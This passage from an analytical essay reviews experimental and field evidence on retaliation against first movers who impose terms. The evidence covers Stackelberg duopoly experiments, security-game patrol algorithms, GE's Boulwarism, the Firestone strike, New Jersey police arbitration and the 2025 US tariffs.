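If the follower sticks to his default 8 units, he gives up 4 in profit and the leader ends up well below her own default profit. Even a mild reaction makes leading unprofitable if it is common. If followers produce on average two-thirds of a unit more than their best response, a leader who produces 12 units earns no more than 64.

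### How followers responded

In the version with changing partners, 22 leaders and 22 followers played ten rounds, and no pair met twice. Leaders produced 10.2 units on average and followers 8.3, although the best response to 10.2 is 6.9. At these average quantities, the follower's extra output lowers the follower's profit by about 2 and the leader's from 70 to 56. The leader would have earned more in the Cournot market, where Huck, Müller and Normann found stable equilibrium play when partners changed. The default here is therefore an observed outcome of play without a leader as well as a theoretical prediction.

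Huck, Müller and Normann also fitted a straight line to the followers' responses. In theory, a follower's best response is to cut his output by about half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces. The fitted line is much flatter, so the gap between what followers did and their best response widens as the leader produces more.

In *Estimating a Parsimonious Model of Inequality Aversion in Stackelberg Duopoly Experiments*, Lau and Leung looked at the individual choices in the same data. Followers best-responded in 112 of the 220 trials, produced more than their best response in 92, and produced less in only 16. Leaders seem to have noticed, since they chose 12 units in about 27 per cent of all trials but in only 14 per cent of those in the ninth round.

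Lau and Leung then estimated a model in which some followers care only about profit and the rest dislike earning less than the leader. They put the second group at 39 per cent and estimated that its members mind being behind more (α = 5.2) than the most envious players Fehr and Schmidt had assumed (α = 4). Such a follower matches the leader's output when she produces between about 7.5 and 11 units. If she produces 12, he produces about 11, giving up 25 of the 36 he could have earned and leaving her a profit of less than 12.

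These estimates make it possible to work out what a leader should do when she can't tell the followers apart:

| Leader produces | Profit if he best-responds | Profit if he dislikes being behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 9 | 67.5 | 54 | 62 |
| 10 | 70 | 40 | 58 |
| 12 | 72 | 12 | 49 |

The leader's best whole number is 8, the most the safe Pareto condition allows. In this market, a leader who cares only about her own profit should follow the condition, although 61 per cent of followers would not retaliate if she broke it.

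However, the default in this market is also an equal split. If the leader produces more than 8, the follower earns less than he would have by default and less than the leader does. The experiment can't show which of these he resents, so it leaves open whether leaders could safely keep an unequal share of a gain that left followers no worse off.

In Huck and Wallace (2002), *Reciprocal strategies and aspiration levels in a Cournot-Stackelberg experiment*, participants played in markets with and without a leader, and followers stated in advance how they would respond to every quantity the leader might choose. These responses again varied fairly little with the leader's quantity. Followers punished leaders who tried to exploit their position and cooperated with those who held back. They were also more aggressive if they had already played in a market without a leader.

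Playing that market first doesn't change the payoffs or the inequality between the firms, so simple inequality aversion doesn't explain why followers would punish more afterwards. A follower who compares his profit with what he used to earn would have an obvious reason to become harsher, and Huck and Wallace take the change in behaviour as a hint that aspirations matter. The earlier market may instead have taught players to regard equal treatment as normal. In either case, a default that people have experienced may provoke more retaliation than one they can only imagine, such as the default in an SPI.

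### Teams and repeated play

Firms and governments usually decide in groups, and in many earlier experiments groups behaved more selfishly than individuals, so a committee might retaliate less than an individual would. Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist*, tested this on 324 students at Tilburg University, using the same market. Some students played alone, and others played in teams of three that chatted online until all members agreed on a quantity. The game lasted either one round or 15. In the 15-round game, opponents were reshuffled each round within a small pool.

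| | Leader's quantity | Follower's quantity | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Stackelberg prediction | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| Individuals, one round | 9.1 | 8.1 | 60 | 54 |
| Teams, one round | 9.3 | 7.7 | 62 | 54 |
| Individuals, 15 rounds | 10.4 | 7.8 | 58 | 43 |
| Teams, 15 rounds | 8.4 | 8.0 | 61 | 59 |

In a single round, individuals and teams did not differ significantly. Over 15 rounds, teams moved further from the Stackelberg prediction than individuals did. Follower teams punished large quantities more harshly and rewarded small ones more than individual followers did, and leader teams produced two fewer units than individual leaders.

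In four other versions, followers stated their full strategies in advance. Leaders earned an average of 65 and 69 in the two one-round versions, but 58 and 59 in the two 15-round versions. Those one-round versions were the only two of the eight in which leaders earned more than the default, and they involved only nine pairs of individuals and six pairs of teams.

Based on their stated strategies, five of the 18 individual followers in the 15-round version always chose the most profitable response in the last two rounds, and two more did so most of the time. Two others punished large quantities in round 14 but best-responded to every quantity in round 15, and another two showed a similar but less clear pattern. Müller and Tan call such players strategic because they punish to teach leaders a lesson and stop when there are no later rounds to influence. The remaining seven include some who kept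 rewarding and punishing to the end and some who are hard to classify.

A leader who commits once, with no later dealings for anyone to influence, has little to fear from strategic punishers, but she still has to worry about people who retaliate because they want to. This may explain why teams were harsher only in the longer game. Müller and Tan suggest that strategic team members side with the profit-maximisers in a one-round game and with the resentful members in a 15-round game.

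The teams' chats fit this explanation. Over 15 rounds, the 12 follower teams held 180 discussions. Half ended in quick agreement on the most profitable response, typically after the leader had produced 7 or 8 units, so much of the best-responding happened when followers had little to resent. Another 45 ended in some form of punishment, close to the 47 rounds in which leaders had produced more than 8 units. When members disagreed about whether to punish or take the profit, the team chose to punish in 20 of 27 cases.

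Cardella and Chiu (2012), in *Stackelberg in the lab*, also suspected that the gap between theory and experiment has to do with how participants make decisions, and they studied group decisions and "cooling-off" periods. A delay should reduce retaliation if followers act out of momentary anger, but not if they punish as a policy. Müller and Tan's teams had to discuss punishment and agree on it unanimously, so momentary anger is unlikely to fully explain the retaliation.

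### Who wants to lead

If leading were worth 72 and following only 36, firms should compete to go first. In a model by Hamilton and Slutsky, each firm can either produce in the first period or wait. A firm that waits sees what the other has done before choosing its own quantity. The model has two equilibria in undominated strategies, and in each, one firm produces the Stackelberg quantity while the other waits.

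Huck, Müller and Normann tested this model in 2002. According to Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), only 5.4 per cent of the observations fit either of these equilibria. About half were Cournot play, collusion or punishment.

Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006) report on another version, in which firms first announce when they will produce and then choose quantities in the announced order. In theory, both firms should pick the first period, because producing early is a dominant strategy. But a substantial share of participants chose the second. Given how participants behaved once the order was settled, producing early was no longer dominant, and a firm did best by choosing the same period as its rival. Followers who punish leaders can thus remove the incentive to lead.

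Leaders may also hold back because they prefer equal payoffs. In *Inequality Aversion Dominates Competitive Behavior in Dynamic Sequential Duopolies*, Kecinski made leading more valuable by letting a firm that was ahead invest its extra profit in lowering its costs for a second period. Theory predicts that the first mover will then earn far more than the second, but the most common outcome was Cournot play. Kecinski attributes this either to fear of punishment or to a preference for equal payoffs. Only fear of punishment would give a selfish first mover a reason to hold back.

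### Patrols and imperfect attackers

Suppose one patrol in a security game divides its time at random between a warehouse and a fuel depot. A thief who knows the odds gains 4 from robbing an unguarded warehouse, 2 from robbing an unguarded depot, and nothing if the patrol is there. The defender loses 1 if he robs the warehouse and 6 if he robs the depot, so she wants him to target the warehouse.

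If the patrol spends a share c of its time at the warehouse, the thief expects to gain 4(1 − c) there and 2c at the depot. The standard Stackelberg schedule sets c at 2/3, the highest share at which the warehouse is still a best response for the thief. If he picks the warehouse, the defender loses 1/3 on average. But he expects the same gain from both targets, and if he picks the depot, she loses 4.

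Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, developed COBRA, an algorithm for defending against human attackers, who may not choose the best target. COBRA assumes that the attacker may pick any target whose payoff to him is within a fixed margin of the best. With a margin of 0.4, the defender in the example lowers c to 0.6. She now loses 0.4 if the thief robs the warehouse, and he would get 0.4 less by robbing the depot instead.

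COBRA also allows for attackers who have seen only a few patrols and therefore lean towards assuming that every target is equally well guarded. Suppose the thief's estimate lies halfway between the true share and one half. The defender can then raise c to 0.7, because he will believe it is 0.6, and her loss falls to 0.3. But this makes her more dependent on his mistake, because if he learns the true odds, he will prefer the depot and she will lose 4.2. In tests with human subjects, COBRA earned the defender more than the standard schedule did.

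A margin treats all choices inside it alike and ignores everything outside it. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues propose an alternative called MATCH. It caps the defender's extra loss at a chosen multiple of what the attacker gives up by picking a target that is worse for him, and it doesn't model how people decide.

In the example, with a multiple of 1, the defender's extra loss if the attacker robs the depot, 6c − (1 − c), must be at most what he gives up by robbing it, 4(1 − c) − 2c. The highest share c that satisfies this is 5/13. The table compares the schedules, and its last row shows the defender's maximin strategy.

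| Schedule | Time at the warehouse | Thief gives up by robbing the depot | Her loss at the warehouse | Her loss at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Stackelberg | 67% | 0 | 0.33 | 4.00 |
| Margin of 0.4 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| MATCH, multiple of 1 | 38% | 1.69 | 0.62 | 2.31 |
| Maximin | 14% | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The bound would also limit a vengeful opponent, since the damage he did could never exceed the chosen multiple of what he was willing to give up. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, if the follower punishes the leader, she loses 2 and he gives up 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that she plays U. If she wants him to play R and accepts a multiple of 2, she has to choose plain D, which happens to meet the safe Pareto condition. But the same multiple also leads to plain D in Bagwell's game, where the follower loses half of his default payoff. MATCH measures how much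 the follower gives up by retaliating and ignores how much reason he has to retaliate.

In the duopoly, the bound offers the leader little protection. A follower who produces x units too many gives up x² in profit and costs the leader Lx, which is L/x times as much. For small x this ratio is very large whatever her output L, so she can't make mild retaliation expensive for him and can only give him less reason to retaliate.

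### Telling errors from hostility

A follower may not choose his best response, either because he makes mistakes or because he bears a grudge. The leader needs to know which, because a better offer can appease a grudge but won't make him better at calculating. A follower who makes mistakes will make fewer of them if he loses more by each one, so the leader should make the response she wants clearly better for him than the others. With a resentful follower, she can also leave him better off.

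In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, these remedies are hard to tell apart because lowering p raises both the follower's payoff and the amount he loses by choosing wrongly. If the leader instead keeps the even lottery and promises him half a unit whatever he does, his payoff returns to the default of 1, which may satisfy a conditional retaliator. But L and R are still equally good for him, so a careless follower is as likely to choose L as before.

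The duopoly separates the two explanations better, because producing x units too many or too few lowers the follower's profit by x², whatever the leader does. If followers only made mistakes, they should produce too much about as often as too little, and err as often after a small leader quantity as after a large one. Such mistakes would not hurt the leader on average, since each extra unit the follower produces lowers her profit by as much as each missing unit raises it, so she should still produce 12.

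Of the 220 responses Lau and Leung counted, 16 were below the best response and 92 were above it. If the 16 were all mistakes, and mistakes were equally likely in either direction, about 16 of the 92 would be mistakes too. That leaves 76 trials, or 35 per cent, in which followers produced too much for some other reason. This is close to the 39 per cent of followers that Lau and Leung classify as averse to being behind.

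Habit could also produce lopsided results, but two findings make it an unlikely explanation. A follower who produces 8 units out of habit, whatever the leader does, will seem to punish her whenever she produces more than 8. But his output wouldn't change with hers, and Müller and Tan found that over 15 rounds, followers on average raised their output as the leader's rose from about 7 to 11 units. The teams also discussed how hard to punish the leader.

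Errors may explain more of the behaviour when firms choose their own timing. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) modelled players who think only a limited number of steps ahead and sometimes choose badly. Their model explains the main features of the 2002 timing data, including first movers who produce more than the Cournot quantity but less than the Stackelberg leader's. A firm in that game has to guess what its rival will do. In the experiments with fixed roles, the follower has seen the leader's quantity and only has to look up his profit in a table, so limited foresight is a much weaker explanation for his behaviour.

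Lau and Leung suggest a further test, in which the leader's quantity is sometimes chosen at random. Followers should make mistakes equally often whether the quantity is random or deliberate, and those who dislike inequality itself should punish equally often in both cases. If followers punish deliberate choices more than random ones, they are reacting to the leader's intentions, as Blount's responders did in the ultimatum game.

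## Imposed terms outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments used students playing for small sums. Employers and governments that impose terms deal with people who have much more at stake and years of bargaining practice. Some of them retaliate, occasionally with great harm to everyone involved. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the commitment, and a response that looks like revenge may be an ordinary attempt to get better terms.

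### General Electric's firm offer

In 1946 a strike forced General Electric (GE), the American electrical equipment maker, into a settlement that it later called a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, a GE vice president, then promoted a new way of bargaining, which critics named Boulwarism. Judge Irving Kaufman described how it worked in a federal appeals court ruling, *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (Kaufman, 1969).

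GE first asked its local managers what the workers wanted and calculated what it could afford. It then made the unions one "fair, firm offer" and advertised it to the workforce through plant newspapers, letters, radio and television. It would change the offer if a union pointed out facts it had overlooked, but not because the union disagreed or threatened to strike.

Advertising the offer committed GE to it by staking the company's reputation on not changing it, as Schelling recommends. Shortly before a strike in 1960, a union negotiator suggested moving some of the money for wage increases into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to GE. The company's chief negotiator refused even this change, explaining that GE "would look ridiculous" if it changed the offer so late.

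The default was probably haggling, in which both sides opened with unreasonable demands and met at a middle point both had foreseen. *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, a law review article, argues that GE's method seemed capable of reaching the same results more efficiently. The workers may therefore have lost no pay. Even the judge who dissented on the main charge said that nobody had challenged the fairness of the offer.

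GE disliked haggling partly because it gave the union credit for concessions that the company had been ready to make all along. Under Boulwarism the union lost that credit, and workers had less reason to join because GE gave non-union employees the same terms. A first mover who compares only wages with the default could leave the union worse off while believing that she has met the safe Pareto condition.

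The International Union of Electrical Workers, which represented about 70,000 GE employees, went on strike in October 1960. It gave up after three weeks and accepted GE's terms before it had seen the full contract. The strike did less damage to Boulwarism, GE's take-it-or-leave-it bargaining, than the union's complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law. The board ruled against GE in 1964, and the appeals court upheld the decision in October 1969. The court still allowed employers to open with their best offer and refuse concessions, but not to combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about their firmness that they could no longer change position. The ruling left wages to the parties but limited GE's ability to commit to an offer.

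A larger strike had begun the day before. According to TIME magazine, a dozen unions representing 147,000 workers united against GE. The company had offered 6 to 10 per cent in the first year and only a promise of new talks for the next two. The unions wanted 10.8 per cent in the first year, 8.3 in the second and 6.5 in the third. *The History of the CBC*, by UE, one of the unions, reports that the strike lasted 102 days and won wage increases and cost-of-living adjustments. Fifth Estate, a radical newspaper, quoted the Wall Street Journal's view that both sides could claim victory, but noted that union members in several cities voted against the settlement.

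Over 102 days, a striker lost about 30 per cent of a year's pay. If the unions had won every increase they asked for, and GE would otherwise have given nothing in the second and third years, the striker would have gained between 28 and 39 per cent of a year's pay over the whole contract. Even complete victory would barely have covered the loss, so the strike made little sense as a bid for higher pay in that contract alone. It may still have been a sensible way to change how GE would bargain later, as in the reputation models, or the workers may simply have been angry. The outcome is consistent with both. GE's chairman told shareholders that prices would rise after the dispute, so the company expected to pass some of the cost on.

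People remember the rounds that led to these two strikes. GE and the electrical workers renewed their contract four times between 1951 and 1955, and in 1958 the union could not find enough support for a strike. TIME's *Labor* reports that in a later round, apparently in 1966, GE raised its offer by a tiny amount 60 hours before a planned strike, and the unions accepted it. The court and the magazine mention national strikes in only two of the nine rounds between 1951 and 1969. Anyone who studied only 1960 and 1969 would greatly overestimate how often a firm offer led to a strike.

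### Defective tyres at Firestone

At the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone, the likely default is easier to identify. Since the 1940s, Firestone's plants had followed a contract that set the pattern for the industry. In 1994, Goodyear's contract set the new pattern, and it gave workers no wage increases beyond the cost of living. The union wanted the same terms at Firestone, but the company demanded 12-hour shifts that alternated between day and night, 30 per cent lower pay for new workers, and less holiday for senior ones.

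After three months without a contract, 4,200 Firestone workers went on strike in July 1994. The company hired 2,300 replacements. When the union offered to return unconditionally in May 1995, Firestone imposed its own terms, which cut some wages by $5.34 an hour to about $12. The two sides did not settle until December 1996, and the settlement left wages about $1 an hour below Goodyear's. Firestone thus kept part of what it had demanded, although the strikers got their jobs back.

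In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas (2002) asked whether the dispute had affected the tyres made at Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois. Their main data were claims for injury or damage involving 2,597 tyres of one size, made between 1991 and 1999. They compared tyres made at Decatur from 1994 to 1996 with those made there in other years, and with tyres from a non-union plant in North Carolina and a plant in Quebec that had a strike but hired no replacements.

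Four years after production, tyres made at Decatur during the dispute had led to at least 15 times as many claims per tyre as those from the other two plants. Some of this gap could reflect lasting differences between the plants or between types of tyre. After adjusting for these, Krueger and Mas estimate that the dispute multiplied claims by about 4.4. Complaints to the federal safety regulator follow a similar pattern, as do Firestone's own engineering tests, which held speed, load and temperature constant.

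The monthly figures suggest that inexperienced replacements and tired workers, who could have made bad tyres without retaliating, were not the whole explanation. Claims were already unusually common for tyres made in early 1994, when Firestone was demanding concessions but had not yet hired replacements or introduced the longer shifts. They were common again for those made when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. Krueger and Mas kept this finding in the version they published in 2004. The pattern suggests that resentment or low morale mattered, but it can't show that anyone made a bad tyre on purpose. According to Quality Magazine, Firestone denied that the dispute played any part.

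In August 2000 Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres. The regulator linked 271 deaths to the Firestone tyres it was investigating, and Econ-Atrocity's *Blowout* reports that Krueger and Mas attribute at least 40 deaths to tyres made in Decatur during the dispute. Much of the harm therefore fell on drivers who had no part in the dispute, and it came to light years too late to influence Firestone's decision in 1994.

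Krueger and Mas warn against generalising, because the data became public only after the tyres had failed. Researchers would probably never have studied a dispute that slightly lowered the quality of a harmless product.

### Police pay in New Jersey

The police study avoids much of this problem because it covers several hundred disputes, whether or not anything went wrong afterwards. Between 1978 and 1996, New Jersey towns that couldn't agree on pay with their police unions usually went to final-offer arbitration. Each side proposed a wage increase, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. The police had no right to strike, so if the arbitrator chose the town's offer, they had to accept it, but they could still decide how hard to work.

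Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, compared 383 arbitration rulings in 255 towns. He measured police performance by the number of crimes solved by arrest per 100,000 residents per month, which averaged about 130 in his main sample. That sample also included 197 towns that never went to arbitration, which helped him separate the effect of the rulings from statewide trends. Before the rulings, this rate was similar in towns where the police later won and towns where they later lost.

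In the year after a ruling, the figure fell by about 10 where the police had lost and rose by about 6 where they had won. The gap of 16 is about 12 per cent of the average. It took around four months to appear and lasted for at least a year. Officers solved fewer assaults, robberies and thefts, but not fewer murders or rapes. A smaller sample of 40 rulings suggests that the quality of their work fell too. Courts were less likely to jail people arrested after a police defeat than after a victory, even on the same charges, perhaps because officers gave prosecutors less evidence.

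Every ruling gave the police a nominal pay rise, and most gave them a rise after inflation. The size of the rise had no measurable effect on their work, but the gap between the award and the union's demand did. Each percentage point of this gap was associated with about 10 fewer solved crimes a month. When the police won, the amount by which the award exceeded the town's offer made no difference. A town that compared its offer with the old contract would therefore have seen no reason for the officers to retaliate, because the relevant comparison was with the union's demand.

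Mas then separated what the police had asked for from what they could expect. On average, the town offered 6.1 per cent, the union asked for 7.7, and the union won about two-thirds of the time. The expected award was therefore about 7.1 per cent, so the police fell one point short when they lost. For the losing unions, each point of shortfall from the expected award was associated with about 18 fewer solved crimes a month. Once Mas accounted for this shortfall, the gap from the union's demand had no measurable effect of its own.

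Suppose two towns each offer 5 per cent and win. In the first, the union asked for 15 per cent and had a 10 per cent chance of getting it, so it expected 6 per cent and got one point less. In the second, the union asked for 7 per cent and had a two-thirds chance, so it expected 6.3 per cent and got 1.3 points less. Mas's estimates predict a slightly stronger reaction in the second town, although the first union ended up much further from its demand.

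Police reactions to arbitration awards are the most direct evidence that people with real jobs react to falling below a default. The expected award is a reasonable guess at what the police would have got by negotiating, since Bloom's *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers* found that salaries set by arbitration in New Jersey did not differ significantly from others. If this reading is right, a first mover has to satisfy only realistic expectations, not inflated demands.

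However, those expectations are an average of a good and a bad outcome, whereas an SPI guarantees only the outcome that would have occurred without it. If Bobbesia expected 3/4 in the desert example but would have ended up with nothing, it may react as the police did after losing, even though the SPI took nothing from it. The police also reacted to defeat itself. When Mas extrapolated to cases where the two offers were almost identical, he still estimated that police solved 13 fewer crimes a month after a defeat than after a victory.

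The officers lost little by responding this way, since they drew the same salary for less work, but the towns may have lost a great deal. Mas considers a typical town with 50 officers who each earn $50,000. Winning saved the town about $75,000 over a two-year contract, but his estimates imply 154 additional crimes. Preventing that many by hiring more police would have cost about $856,000, more than 11 times the saving. The crime figures are much less certain than the arrest figures, and the increase in crime after police defeats is not statistically distinguishable from the small change after police victories. Most of the additional crimes were also against property and may have been minor.

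Mas can't tell whether the officers wanted to punish the town or were just disappointed. The harm to the town is the same either way, but a disappointed officer may respond differently to threats or apologies than one who wants revenge. Only about 9 per cent of expired police contracts led to arbitration over pay, and officers in towns that settled without it may already have been less inclined to retaliate.

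### The tariffs of 2025

Governments responded differently when the United States raised its tariffs in April 2025. Executive Order 14257 set a rate of at least 10 per cent for most trading partners, with higher rates for many. It also warned that the president might raise the duties further on countries that retaliated and lower them for countries that changed their trade policies.

Nearly all of these countries were worse off than under the tariffs they had faced before, but few retaliated. This suggests that being worse off is not usually enough to provoke retaliation.

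| Partner | Response | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Matched the new 34 per cent tariff, then escalated until the rates were 145 per cent on its goods and 125 per cent on American ones | Both sides cut their rates by 115 points in a truce in May |
| Canada | Had already put 25 per cent on C$30 billion of American goods in March, in reply to earlier tariffs | Dropped most of its tariffs in September, but kept those on steel, aluminium and cars |
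| European Union | Prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them | Accepted a 15 per cent ceiling on most of its exports |
| Japan | Did not retaliate | Accepted 15 per cent and promised $550 billion of investment |

At their peak, the tariffs between China and the United States were high enough to stop much of their trade, which hurt both. China got a truce, but its exports still faced higher American tariffs than Japan's or Europe's. China was also unusually well placed to retaliate, because American manufacturers depended on its rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Japan and most EU members rely on the United States for their defence and had more to fear from a lasting quarrel. The pattern fits governments weighing the consequences of retaliation better than it fits anger over a loss, though a handful of countries is too few to be sure.

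It is also unclear what these governments would have regarded as the default. Donald Trump had campaigned on a general tariff, so some may have expected one and compared the April rates with that. China may have imposed its tariffs as an ordinary bargaining move, to secure a truce on better terms.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law behind the April order does not authorise tariffs, and the administration turned to other trade laws. Countries that had made concessions to escape the order's higher rates had responded to a commitment that lasted less than eleven months. Some governments that did not retaliate may have been waiting to see whether the tariffs would survive. If so, their restraint is weak evidence that they would have tolerated a permanent loss.
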